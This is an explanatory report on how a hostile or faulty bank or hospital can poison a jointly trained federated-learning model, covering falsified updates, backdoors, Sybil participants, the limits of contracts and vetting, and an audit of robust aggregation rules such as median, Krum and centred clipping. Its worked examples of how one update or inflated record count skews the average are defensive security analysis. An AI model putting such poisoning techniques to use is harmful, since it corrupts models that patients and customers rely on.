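# Malicious participants in AI models trained jointly by banks or hospitals

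## How institutions train a model together, and what a malicious one can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that stay with whoever collected them. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The server merges the changes and sends back the updated model. Researchers call this cross-silo federated learning when the parties are a few organisations rather than millions of phones. A silo is a store of data that outsiders cannot reach. The organisations that contribute are called participants, and the party that runs the server, and usually manages the contracts, is called the coordinator.

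Hospitals have used joint training for diagnosis, and banks have used it for fraud detection and credit rating. It is designed so that no participant can see another's records, which also makes it hard to catch a participant that sends in something harmful.

### Why the records stay apart

Hospitals train models together because each often has too few patients of its own. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used heart-disease records from four sites, including Cleveland, with 199 patients for training, and Switzerland, with 30. Malkani trained the joint model with and without each site, then tested it on that site's patients. Leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 percentage points, and by up to 42.0 points in the same test on skin-lesion images from six centres. These are the worst cases among many combinations of hospital and training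 rule, and they compare one joint model with another, not with a model the hospital could have built alone. Still, a model trained only on other hospitals' patients can work badly for a newcomer's patients, which is a good reason to join the training instead of waiting for the finished model.

Lenders have a similar shortage. A bank knows how its own customers repaid and which of its own transactions were fraudulent, but much less about other banks' customers. The Chinese bank WeBank has used federated learning to rate the credit of small enterprises, according to *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks on the method (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

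The law often prevents institutions from copying all their data into one database, which would be simpler than training a model jointly. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, study or use cross-silo systems, and they name data-protection law as a driver of interest in the method, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the American health-privacy statute HIPAA. Rules also differ between American states, and every organisation's legal team has to approve a project.

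Confidentiality and competition would stop institutions from pooling many of their records even if the law allowed it. In some industries a firm's data gives it an advantage over its rivals, so the firm guards the data. One researcher whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed had built a prototype fraud detector for a company that would not disclose even its fraud rate, so the researcher used typical figures for the industry.

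### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for mobile phones. Among hospitals, one round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends every participant the current model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records for an agreed amount of work, for example a few passes through the data.
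3. Each participant sends back its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the old model and opens the next round with the result.

The average usually gives more weight to participants with more records. If participant k has n_k records, all K participants together have n, and Δ_k is the update from participant k, then the new model is

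$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where w_t is the model at the start of the round and the fraction n_k/n is the participant's data share. McMahan and colleagues average the trained models rather than the changes to them. The result is the same, because the data shares add up to one. Training repeats the round many times: Malkani's clinical models ran for between 101 and 243 rounds.

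Sending every participant the current model in each round helps averaging work, because they all start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared start by training two digit-recognition models on 600 images each, with no image in common. Averaging the two produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full dataset than either model did. In ordinary practice, this shared start means that a hostile participant receives the complete model in every round and can study it before deciding what to send.

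Real models have anything from a handful of parameters to many millions, but the coordinator does the same arithmetic for each, so a single parameter is enough to show the weakness. Suppose that three hospitals have equal data shares. Two of them train honestly and send updates of 1.0 and 1.2. The third sends −5.2. The average is

(1.0 + 1.2 − 5.2) / 3 = −3.0 / 3 = −1.0

Honest training would have raised the parameter by about 1.1, but one of the three participants lowered it by 1.0 instead by submitting an update of −5.2. An update of −32.2 would have brought the average to −10. Malkani points out that FedAvg is a linear combination of the updates, so one corrupted institution can push the joint model arbitrarily far.

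Weighting each update by the hospital's share of the data makes this attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If the third hospital holds 10% of the records and the other two hold 45% each, an update of −5.2 leaves the weighted average at +0.47, and the hospital would have to send −19.9 to bring it down to −1.0. But the coordinator usually also trusts the record counts that hospitals report. A hospital with 100 of 1,000 records that claims to have 1,000 raises its weight from 10% to about 53%. Malkani assumes truthful counts in the experiments and warns that inflated counts would make weighted rules fail sooner. Robust aggregation, a family of alternatives to the plain average, limits how far a few bad updates can move the result.

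### Phones and institutions, rows and columns

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) notes that most research has concentrated on the other main form of federated learning, cross-device training, in which the participants are phones or similar devices. The Google keyboard is the best-known example. The comparison below draws on the table of typical characteristics in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field.

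| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Phones and other devices, up to 10 billion | Organisations, typically 2 to 100 |
| Who joins a round | A fresh sample; most devices take part once | Nearly everyone, every time |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular device | The server knows each participant by name |
| How the data divide | By person | By person or by type of information |

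The lower end of the cross-silo range is the realistic one for medicine. Malkani observes that FLamby, a collection of seven real healthcare datasets used to test federated methods, has two to six institutions per dataset.

With so few participants, a single malicious one can do more damage. If the −5.2 update were averaged with equal weight among 999 phones that each send 1.1, the average would fall only from 1.10 to 1.09. Avent and colleagues say that an adversary with one client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but "could have enormous impact" in the cross-silo one. A bank or hospital also takes part in round after round, so an attacker inside it can watch how its updates affect the model and adjust them. However, the coordinator of a consortium knows who every participant is and can contact them, which isn't possible with a million anonymous phones.

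The last row of the table separates two kinds of joint training. In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same kinds of data on different people, as when several hospitals each have scans and diagnoses for their own patients. Federated averaging is horizontal. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different data on the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one town that share many customers, where the bank has account histories and the retailer has purchases. Participants in vertical training exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of whole-model updates, which gives a malicious participant different opportunities for attack.

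### What a bad participant can do

A participant can try to damage the model in two main ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training records and then trains on them normally. A hospital might mark malignant lesions as benign, or a bank might mark fraudulent payments as genuine. In model poisoning, it sends a falsified update instead of one from honest training, as the third hospital did in the example above. Data poisoning requires only access to the records, not to the training software, but model poisoning lets the attacker choose the update more freely. Avent and colleagues point out that every data-poisoning attack results in an altered update, so a defence that could withstand any update would also withstand corrupted records. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no proof. Zhang and colleagues add a hybrid class, in which the attacker tampers with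 both the records and the training.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which someone is likely to notice eventually. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels a green car as a bird whenever a small mark is added to the picture, but classifies everything else correctly. Similarly, a fraud detector with a backdoor would approve any payment with a certain odd combination of details. The usual tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the model remains accurate on ordinary cases.

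Attacks between these extremes are also possible. Avent and colleagues mention one that degrades the model on all but a small subset of the data. An institution training a model with its competitors might naturally want this, since the model would work for its own customers and fail for the rest.

A participant can free ride, without corrupting anything, by contributing little or nothing of value and still receiving the same finished model as everyone else. According to Kuo and colleagues, the members with the least data, or the worst, often stand to gain most from a shared model, so collaborations tend to form among organisations of similar size. A free rider's nearly worthless updates do some harm by diluting the good ones, but the larger harm may be that others become less willing to contribute.

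A participant can also follow every step of the procedure and use what it receives to infer facts about other people's records. This risk is especially high in small federations. If two hospitals have equal shares of the data, each can recover the other's update exactly by doubling the average and subtracting its own update. For example, if the average is 1.1 and one hospital sent 1.0, the other must have sent 1.2. Updates can reveal a lot about the underlying data. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model in which the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a user has typed. They add that larger neural networks are harder to attack, but that attacks remain possible.

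### Who it may be, and what the coordinator can tell

The most obvious threat is a member that intends harm. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) assumes an adversarial bank that submits random noise, corrupted numbers or a backdoor. A competitor may have milder motives, such as keeping its best data to itself while learning what it can about its rivals' customers. An insider, such as an engineer who maintains the records, can poison them without the institution's knowledge, and an intruder who has broken into a hospital's systems can send anything the hospital could send. In the last two cases the institution is itself a victim, so its good character and its signature on a contract offer little protection.

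An attacker may also invent participants. In this Sybil attack, a single entity joins under several names and gains weight in the average with each one. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes checking identities before admitting anyone. It treats credentialed hospitals that poison their own updates as a separate threat. An identity check would not stop them. In a consortium of six hospitals that already know one another, a malicious member looks like a more pressing worry than an invented one.

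An honest site can also cause problems through a fault. Malkani lists failing hardware, badly calibrated imaging equipment and errors in mapping labels from one coding system to another. Such errors are easy to make. A finance participant told Kuo and colleagues that one party's "address" field may be another's "location", and a platform developer told them that many companies still keep their data in spreadsheets. Avent and colleagues judge that non-malicious failures generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. They add that the server cannot directly see even a mistake as crude as inverted pixels in the training images.

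The coordinator often cannot tell from an update whether it results from malice or error, or who was responsible. Two hospitals might have identical records in which the labels "disease" and "no disease" are swapped, because a technician misread the codebook at one and an insider swapped them deliberately at the other. The same training on the same records produces the same update, so no analysis of the update can show which happened. A falsified update also looks the same whether it comes from the hospital's management or from an intruder. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which proposes a framework for banks and hospitals, therefore puts local faults, poisoned data and compromised machines into a single class. Members of this class are called Byzantine participants, after the term in distributed computing for a component that may send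 anything, through malice or error. Designers of defences write f for the number of Byzantine participants that a defence assumes.

An honest participant with unusual data can also look like an attacker. In Malkani's heart-disease data, when nobody was attacking, the updates furthest from the rest came from the small Swiss site. Some misbehaviour, however, looks normal. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which a participant copies an honest member's update. The copy over-represents that member's data and is indistinguishable from a legitimate update. A participant that only wants to infer other people's records does not need to send anything irregular.

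An accidental labelling error stays the same until someone finds it, and the hospital will want to know about it. An attacker who takes part in every round can change the records or the updates as training proceeds, so a defence that handles accidental faults well may still fail against an attacker.

### The check that privacy removes

An organisation that buys data can usually inspect it by comparing a sample with the source documents and asking about anything that looks odd. In federated learning, nobody outside a hospital or bank may inspect its records, because the institutions collaborate on the condition that their records stay hidden. The central trust problem is that the privacy that makes joint training possible also prevents this check. Zhang and colleagues also attribute federated learning's vulnerability to attack to the limited view of local data and local training.

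There are no good substitutes for inspecting the data. Avent and colleagues found that the backdoor defences available at the time required careful examination of the training data, a separate set of similar data for testing, or full control of the training process, and that a federation may have none of these. The coordinator can see each participant's update unless the participants use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only the sum of the updates. A consortium that adopts this protocol to protect patients or customers gives up some of the limited evidence it had for detecting an attack.

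The participants also have to trust the coordinator. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the method still needs "some trust of the server". The two 2026 designs for banks and hospitals both assume a coordinator that combines the updates correctly but tries to learn what it can from them. The framework that covers both sectors therefore uses differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what an update can reveal about any one record. A coordinator that falsifies the result would be worse, because it doesn't need to outweigh the other participants' updates. Avent and colleagues say that an adversary who compromised the coordinator could easily carry out both untargeted attacks and backdoors. In every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about, a single trusted entity ran the process. In most of them it was the participant that led the consortium, so when competing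 banks train a model together, the coordinator may be one of the competitors.

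## Contracts and vetting in today's federations

Banks and hospitals that train a model together usually know one another. They negotiate and sign a contract before training starts, and each of them wants the finished model to work. A bank that sabotaged the model would damage its own tool and risk a lawsuit or prosecution if the others found out. An outsider who had broken into the bank would usually make more by stealing money or customer records than by spoiling a fraud detector. It is therefore reasonable to argue that malicious participants are a minor worry in practice, and the people who run these systems mostly behave as if they are.

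### What the contracts do

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2025. Eleven worked on systems in production and ten on proofs of concept, mostly in healthcare and finance. All said their projects ran under legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover, among other things, the training procedure, the data each participant should bring, who may use the model, and the penalties for breaking the terms.

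Kuo and colleagues conclude that these contracts add no defence against an attack. The contracts give participants a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead. A penalty clause cannot keep a falsified update out of the average. It may discourage a participant from sending one and may make the culprit pay afterwards, but only if the others can detect the falsification and prove who did it. The update alone is often not enough to do either.

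Besides setting penalties, a contract can make the coordinator more likely to hear about a problem, provided that a site has noticed it. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, a practical guide from 2026, recommends a written agreement even when only two sites take part. The agreement should cover matters such as how a site reports a breach, how the others learn of changes to a dataset or to the training code, and which obligations continue after a site leaves.

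Some interviewees considered privacy technology unnecessary for their use. One healthcare platform developer said that the platform's current collaborations did not require it. The developer instead reassured prospective participants with accreditations, a specialist in governance and regulation, and an explanation that no data would leave the site. Without privacy technology, the coordinator can look at each update, so leaving it out does not make poisoning easier and may make it harder. But the choice does show how much these projects depend on trust, and an interviewee from a financial firm thought that people would eventually not want to trust a single party.

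For now, that single party also admits participants and monitors training. An interviewee at another financial firm said outside organisations did not want to talk to each other and dealt only with the interviewee's firm. Under that arrangement, the only information a participant has about the others is what the coordinator has checked and passed on.

Coordinators can't check everything. Some hospital IT departments refused to give one platform's developers administrative access, and the developers expected to have to send researchers to the hospitals. Refusing access is sensible security, but it means outsiders know less about what is running on the hospital's systems.

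### The argument from cost

In 2021, when most work on federated learning concerned phones, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues) made a detailed case against worrying about malicious participants. It objected that earlier studies gave attackers implausible resources, typically control of 20 to 50% of all participants. For the Google keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

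"Back to the Drawing Board" sorts attacks by what the attacker can see, what it can control and how often it acts, and treats two kinds as realistic. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a participant's training data once, before training begins, and never sees the model. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the participant's software, sees the model and adapts its falsified updates as training goes on. Because breaking into devices is expensive, the paper estimates that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

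Under those limits, even plain averaging held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to the server sampling only a small fraction of the phones for each round, which leaves many rounds with no attacker. Banks and hospitals lack this protection because nearly every participant joins every round.

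Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test direct poisoning of the model in cross-silo training because they judged it too unlikely. They argued that an attacker would have to break into a large institution with professionally maintained software and stay there for a long time. Otherwise, several institutions would have to collude in breach of their contracts, or one would have to hack another and risk prosecution.

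The researchers did test data poisoning, in a federation of 50 institutions. A small percentage of the institutions' customers or patients supplied mislabelled data, each up to 100 times as much as an average person. The researchers either spread these people evenly across the institutions or concentrated them in a few, and report no impact on the model in either case, even with plain averaging.

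That result does not apply to a small federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain it by the large number of honest institutions, which outweigh the few bad ones. A single bad institution makes up 2% of a federation of 50 but 25% of a federation of four hospitals, the same proportion they called unrealistic for phones. They studied only untargeted attacks, so their experiment is not evidence of safety against backdoors.

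Their argument about contracts is weakest for quiet sabotage, which contracts deter least because they punish only breaches that somebody has noticed. They themselves chose untargeted attacks partly because small losses of accuracy are hard to notice. In their example, a model that should reach 85% accuracy reaches only 78 to 82%, and its owner, who has no reliable benchmark, assumes that is the best achievable. They also suggest that a firm could gain an advantage by causing such losses in its competitors' services.

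### How hospitals joined real federations

Published accounts of hospital federations partly show what the participants checked. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The University of Pennsylvania led the initiative, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the project's software library.

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a jointly trained model for outlining tumours, using data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites across six continents. Of these sites, 49 trained the model, 16 had only supplied cases to an older public dataset, and six stayed out of training so that the team could test the model on their patients. On the participants' own test cases, the joint model outlined the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery,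 33% better than a model trained on the public data alone.

To join, a site needed suitable data and approval from its ethics board. After that, the hospitals did much of the vetting. Their information-security officers interviewed the organisers, and their security teams could read the platform's source code. The organisers identified a technical lead at each site, tested the connection and the hardware, and supplied common software for preparing the scans. They also wrote a detailed protocol for labelling the tumours, with examples of common errors, and held interactive sessions to explain it.

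Pati and colleagues describe the network as one of "trusted sites" and say that authentication relied on personal communication between them. They considered the network sufficiently secure with encrypted connections and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield a running program from interference. They listed poisoned updates among the remaining threats.

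One participant, Site 48, trained on faulty labels anyway, including some incorrect tumour outlines. It had 46 cases, under 1% of the total at the 49 training sites. The organisers monitored the joint model's accuracy during training, but this revealed only errors large enough to lower the overall score. They found the problem after training by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low on local cases. The joint model had kept improving throughout, which Pati and colleagues attributed to the site's small size. They could not say how much better the model would have been without the bad labels.

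This is good evidence that a federation of 49 sites can tolerate a small site's mistakes. It is less reassuring about vetting, because the problem went unnoticed until the end even though nobody at Site 48 was known to be hiding anything. Pati and colleagues had inspected the scores by hand and recommend automatic alerts when a site's score is too low, which should catch more honest errors. But only the site can see the cases behind its scores, so a dishonest site could keep correctly labelled cases for testing while training on bad ones.

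The project's software has remained available since the original training run. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) covers the FeTS challenge, a public competition that grew out of the initiative. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026), a review, lists the FeTS tool as open source and suitable for joint training, and notes that the 2024 challenge evaluated six teams.

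EXAM, a project from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, was smaller but moved much faster. Twenty institutions trained a model that used chest X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. Ittai Dayan, co-founder of the company Rhino Health, and Mona Flores, head of medical AI at NVIDIA, led the study, according to Rhino Health's press release *Study Published in Nature Medicine Shows Positive Impact of Leveraging Federated Learning*.

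The organisers recruited the institutions between March and May 2020 and had released a model by the end of October. The relevant ethics boards reviewed the work, and a single board, at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, covered five of the 20 institutions. The added security measures dealt with privacy, because the team worried that someone might intercept the updates and reconstruct patients' images. The team found that the model performed comparably when each hospital shared only the largest quarter of its parameter changes. Sharing fewer changes limits what an eavesdropper can learn, but it doesn't reveal whether a hospital computed them honestly.

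The choice of the final EXAM model also depended on honest reporting by the participants. After each round, every hospital tested the joint model on its own patients and sent the score to the server, which picked the version with the best average score. A hospital that sent false scores could have influenced that choice. Rhino Health says that its commercial platform builds on the study's findings. The original team described the model as a research tool that no regulator had approved.

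Other projects have relied on similar checks. In *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (2025), each institution obtained its own ethics approval and sent a copy to the lead partner, a Dutch clinic. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (2025) describes three sites that used one central server and ordinary federated averaging, but added commercial software to govern how they work together. The worked example of the −5.2 update also has three participants and a plain average.

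These checks mainly establish that a hospital is allowed to use its data and knows how to prepare it. They were never meant to detect a hospital that deliberately prepares its data incorrectly.

### An intruder has signed nothing

A contract binds the institution and, less directly, its staff. It does not constrain someone who breaks into a hospital's network and sends updates in the hospital's name. The connection would still be encrypted and the other participants would still know their contact at the hospital, so neither safeguard would reveal the intrusion. A trusted execution environment could make it harder to replace the agreed training program, but it would not detect labels that someone had changed before the program read them.

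Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that large data breaches happen, but argue that they are short-lived and can only steal information, not change an institution's infrastructure. They say model poisoning requires the attacker to stay for much of the training. This is a fair point about subtle attacks that adapt from round to round, and the requirement probably rules out many ordinary criminals.

An intruder has less need to stay in the federation for a cruder attack. Under plain averaging, one large enough update can ruin the model, so the intruder would need to take part in only one round. But everyone would notice a ruined model, and a coordinator that had kept the previous round's copy could restore it.

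Data poisoning is more troubling, because the attacker can do it once and leave. Altered labels stay in the records until somebody corrects them, and until then the hospital unknowingly trains on them in every round. The faulty labels at Site 48 lasted through training in this way. The attacker does need permission to change records, while a data thief only needs to read them. An employee who maintains the records may already have that permission.

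The EXAM team carried out 140 separate training runs between August and October 2020. Even if many overlapped, a typical run probably lasted days or weeks, so an intruder would not have needed months of access to be present for a whole run. They would still have had to guess which run would produce the released model.

Contracts can help here indirectly. Participants can require a certain standard of security from one another, insist on prompt notice of a break-in, and agree in advance that the coordinator may suspend a site. The institution has a reason to keep these promises, even though the intruder has none. These terms also depend on the institution discovering the break-in.

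Several researchers told Kuo and colleagues that they wanted a way to remove one participant's contribution from a finished model. If a method merges separately trained models in a single step, the coordinator can subtract the unwanted one. In ordinary federated averaging, each participant's later updates build on everyone's earlier ones, so removing one participant's contribution means retraining from scratch. A consortium that discovers a compromised hospital late may be tempted to keep the model and hope that the damage is small.

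The argument from contracts is persuasive about an institution's management, because a hospital's directors have little to gain from sabotage and a lot to lose. It is much less persuasive about a rogue employee or an intruder, and contracts alone do not correct honest mistakes.

### What the record of incidents can show

The accounts of working federations describe only one bad contribution in detail. It came from Site 48, and Pati and colleagues treat it as a data quality problem. Kuo and colleagues describe no attacks on their interviewees' projects, but they were studying obstacles to adoption rather than collecting reports of incidents.

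This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, partly because there have been few chances for one. A platform developer told Kuo and colleagues that there were not yet many large-scale success stories, and a researcher on a financial project expected the first major application in finance to come from two big banks trying joint training. Criminals also have little reason to attack a method that few institutions use for important decisions, though that could change if banks came to rely on joint models to stop fraudulent payments.

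Attacks could also happen without becoming public. Kuo and colleagues found that academics can see little of how real deployments work. A bank that suspected a partner of sabotage could settle the matter under the contract, with no obvious reason to publish the details. Often nobody would suspect anything, since even the faulty labels at Site 48 went unnoticed until training had finished.

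## One hostile hospital among four or six

Contracts cannot block a falsified update, but the coordinator can limit its effect by replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule. Malkani notes that researchers usually test these rules on 20 to 100 simulated participants, created by dividing up a standard dataset. Medical federations are much smaller, and their largest member may hold many times as many records as the smallest, so success in the usual tests is weak evidence that a rule will work for them.

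### Replacing the average

Suppose six equally weighted hospitals each send an update for a single parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.12. The sixth sends −5.2, which lowers the average of all six to 0.07. The coordinator doesn't know which hospital is hostile but assumes there is at most one, so f = 1.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With an even number of hospitals, it averages the two middle values, here 1.0 and 1.1, to get 1.05. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and the f lowest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example, it drops −5.2 and 1.5 and gives 1.03. Neither result would change if the sixth hospital had sent −5,200 instead of −5.2.

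Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each update Δ_i the score

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where N_i contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The coordinator adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, each update has three neighbours. The update of 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of the six, while the hostile update scores about 114, so the result is 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores, which here recovers the honest average of 1.12. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, then drops 2f extreme values of each parameter and averages the others.

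The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-\Delta_i\rVert$$

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For a full model the two differ, because the geometric median treats each update as one point. It minimizes the sum of distances rather than squared distances, so a very distant update has no more influence than a moderately distant one.

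Centred clipping keeps the average but limits how far each update can pull it. The coordinator starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's result, and computes

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

Any difference longer than τ shrinks to length τ. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the hostile update counts as a pull of −0.5 instead of −6.2, and the result is 1.02. The coordinator has to choose τ, and a good choice depends on how much the honest updates differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes setting τ automatically as an open question, although simple choices worked well in the paper's experiments.

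All of these rules look good in the example because the hostile value stands out. A real model has many parameters, and an attacker can spread a harmful change across them so that no single value looks extreme.

### How many hospitals each rule needs

Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f hostile ones, and Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3. For one hostile hospital, that means five participants for Krum and seven for Bulyan. In a federation of four, Krum would score each update only on its distance from the nearest other update, so any two hospitals that happened to send similar updates could decide the result.

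| Rule | 4 hospitals, 1 hostile | 6 hospitals, 1 hostile | 6 hospitals, 2 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Valid | Same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Too few | Valid | Too few |
| Bulyan | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| Geometric median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Centred clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The table follows Malkani and assumes equal weights. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median. If two of the four are hostile, no rule is valid, because the honest hospitals are no longer a majority.

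Meeting a count condition makes a rule mathematically usable but doesn't guarantee an accurate model. The condition also doesn't depend on how patients are divided among the hospitals.

### Trying every hospital as the attacker

Malkani tested eight rules, counting the plain average, on three datasets from the FLamby collection, each divided as the real institutions had divided it.

| Dataset | Task | Participants | Largest data share | Smallest data share |
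|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Diagnosis | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | Predicting survival | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% |
| Skin lesions | Classifying images | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% |

The audit covers versions of the rules that treat all hospitals equally and versions that weight them by number of records. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. The attacks ranged from swapped labels and random noise to falsified updates designed to resemble honest ones. Most configurations ran 20 times with different random starting conditions. Malkani excluded 30,130 training runs for which the rule was invalid, leaving 54,214.

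The most useful part of the design is a set of matched runs in which the attacker is simply absent. When a large hospital turns hostile, the others lose its honest data as well as suffering its attack, and an ordinary test mixes the two. Malkani separates them:

total change = (attacker absent − everyone honest) + (attacker present − attacker absent)

The first bracket is data loss and the second is attack damage. Except under the random-noise attack, the remaining hospitals process the same records in the same order in all three runs, so chance differences largely cancel out.

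One hostile hospital lowered the score of the model trained with equal-weight averaging by a mean of 6.6 points on heart disease, 8.8 on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions, across all attackers and attacks. The robust rules reduced the loss to between 1.5 and 2.9 points on breast cancer and between 2.2 and 5.5 on skin lesions. These are percentage points of accuracy, except on breast cancer, where the score measures how often the model correctly predicts which of two patients will die sooner.

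In the heart disease federation, which had only four hospitals, the equal-weight robust rules barely improved average accuracy under attack. They ended at 64.1 to 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging.

### When the largest centre attacks

On the skin-lesion data, a size-weighted median can give control to the hospital it most needs to guard against. For each parameter, this defence sorts the hospitals' values, weights each by its hospital's share of the data, and picks the value at which the running total of weights reaches one half. Centre 0 holds 53.4% of the images, so the total always reaches one half at its value, wherever that falls in the order, and the median copies centre 0's entire update.

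This makes the model worse even when nobody attacks. Accuracy at centre 1 fell to 43.1%, from 74.3% with size-weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving the federation, so they gained almost nothing by taking part. The weighted geometric median behaved almost the same way, because the other five centres together could not outweigh centre 0.

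When centre 0 attacked, the falls in accuracy divided as follows, in percentage points:

| Rule | Data loss, equal weights | Attack damage, equal weights | Data loss, weighted by size | Attack damage, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.6 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 7.7 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
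| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, most of the median's drop in accuracy came from the missing images, and the attack lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points. With size weights, the attack lowered accuracy by 25.1 points and left the model at about 12%, no better than guessing among eight types of lesion. The weighted trimmed mean avoided this drop because it counts each centre once when it discards extreme values, and applies the weights only to the values that remain.

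A consortium has good reason to weight hospitals by size, because weighting raised the accuracy of plain averaging on skin lesions from 49.6% to 54.8% when everyone was honest. Malkani recommends either applying the weights after trimming or using centred clipping with equal weights. Centred clipping barely reduced accuracy when nobody attacked, and it limited the loss to 2.9 points on heart disease and skin lesions when the largest hospital attacked. It did less well on breast cancer, where an attack by the Northeast region caused a loss of 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median.

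Weighting hospitals by size can matter even when the attacker holds a minority of the records. The Northeast region holds 28.6% of the breast-cancer patients, and size weights raised the damage its attack did under the median from 3.6 to 7.9 points.

The heart-disease results complicate the advice against weighting hospitals by size. When Cleveland attacked, the equal-weight median lost 19.1 points because Cleveland's honest data was missing, and the attack itself made no real difference. Malkani reads this as a defence that worked, and warns that a consortium without matched runs might wrongly discard it. But equal-weight averaging lost only 8.2 points from the same missing data, so much of the 19.1-point loss came from using a median on three hospitals. The size-weighted median lost only 8.8 points in total. Hungary held 59.9% of the remaining records, so the size-weighted median essentially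 copied Hungary's model, which happened to suit the other hospitals. That was luck rather than robustness, but it shows why a consortium should compare total losses as well as the damage from the attack.

### Which honest hospitals lose influence

A rule that reduces the influence of unusual updates will also reduce the influence of honest hospitals with unusual patients. Malkani measured this effect without an attacker present by dividing each hospital's actual influence on the joint model by its nominal share. A value of 1 means the hospital had its full share of influence.

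In the heart-disease federation, the equal-weight rules gave Switzerland, the smallest hospital, between 0.49 and 0.66 of its nominal influence. The pattern reversed on the other two datasets, where the larger institutions tended to send the most distant updates, and the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping reduced their influence. On the skin-lesion model, the median reduced Centre 0's influence to 0.48 of its nominal value and raised the smallest centre's to more than one and a half times its nominal value. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, although on only 88 test images.

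Krum produces the most extreme results because it adopts one hospital's update in full. On breast cancer, it gave Canada, which had 40 training patients, nearly three quarters of the influence, 4.4 times its nominal share of one sixth. The model's score fell from 82.0 to 69.0 even though no hospital was attacking. On skin lesions, Krum's accuracy was 23.2%, less than half that of the plain average.

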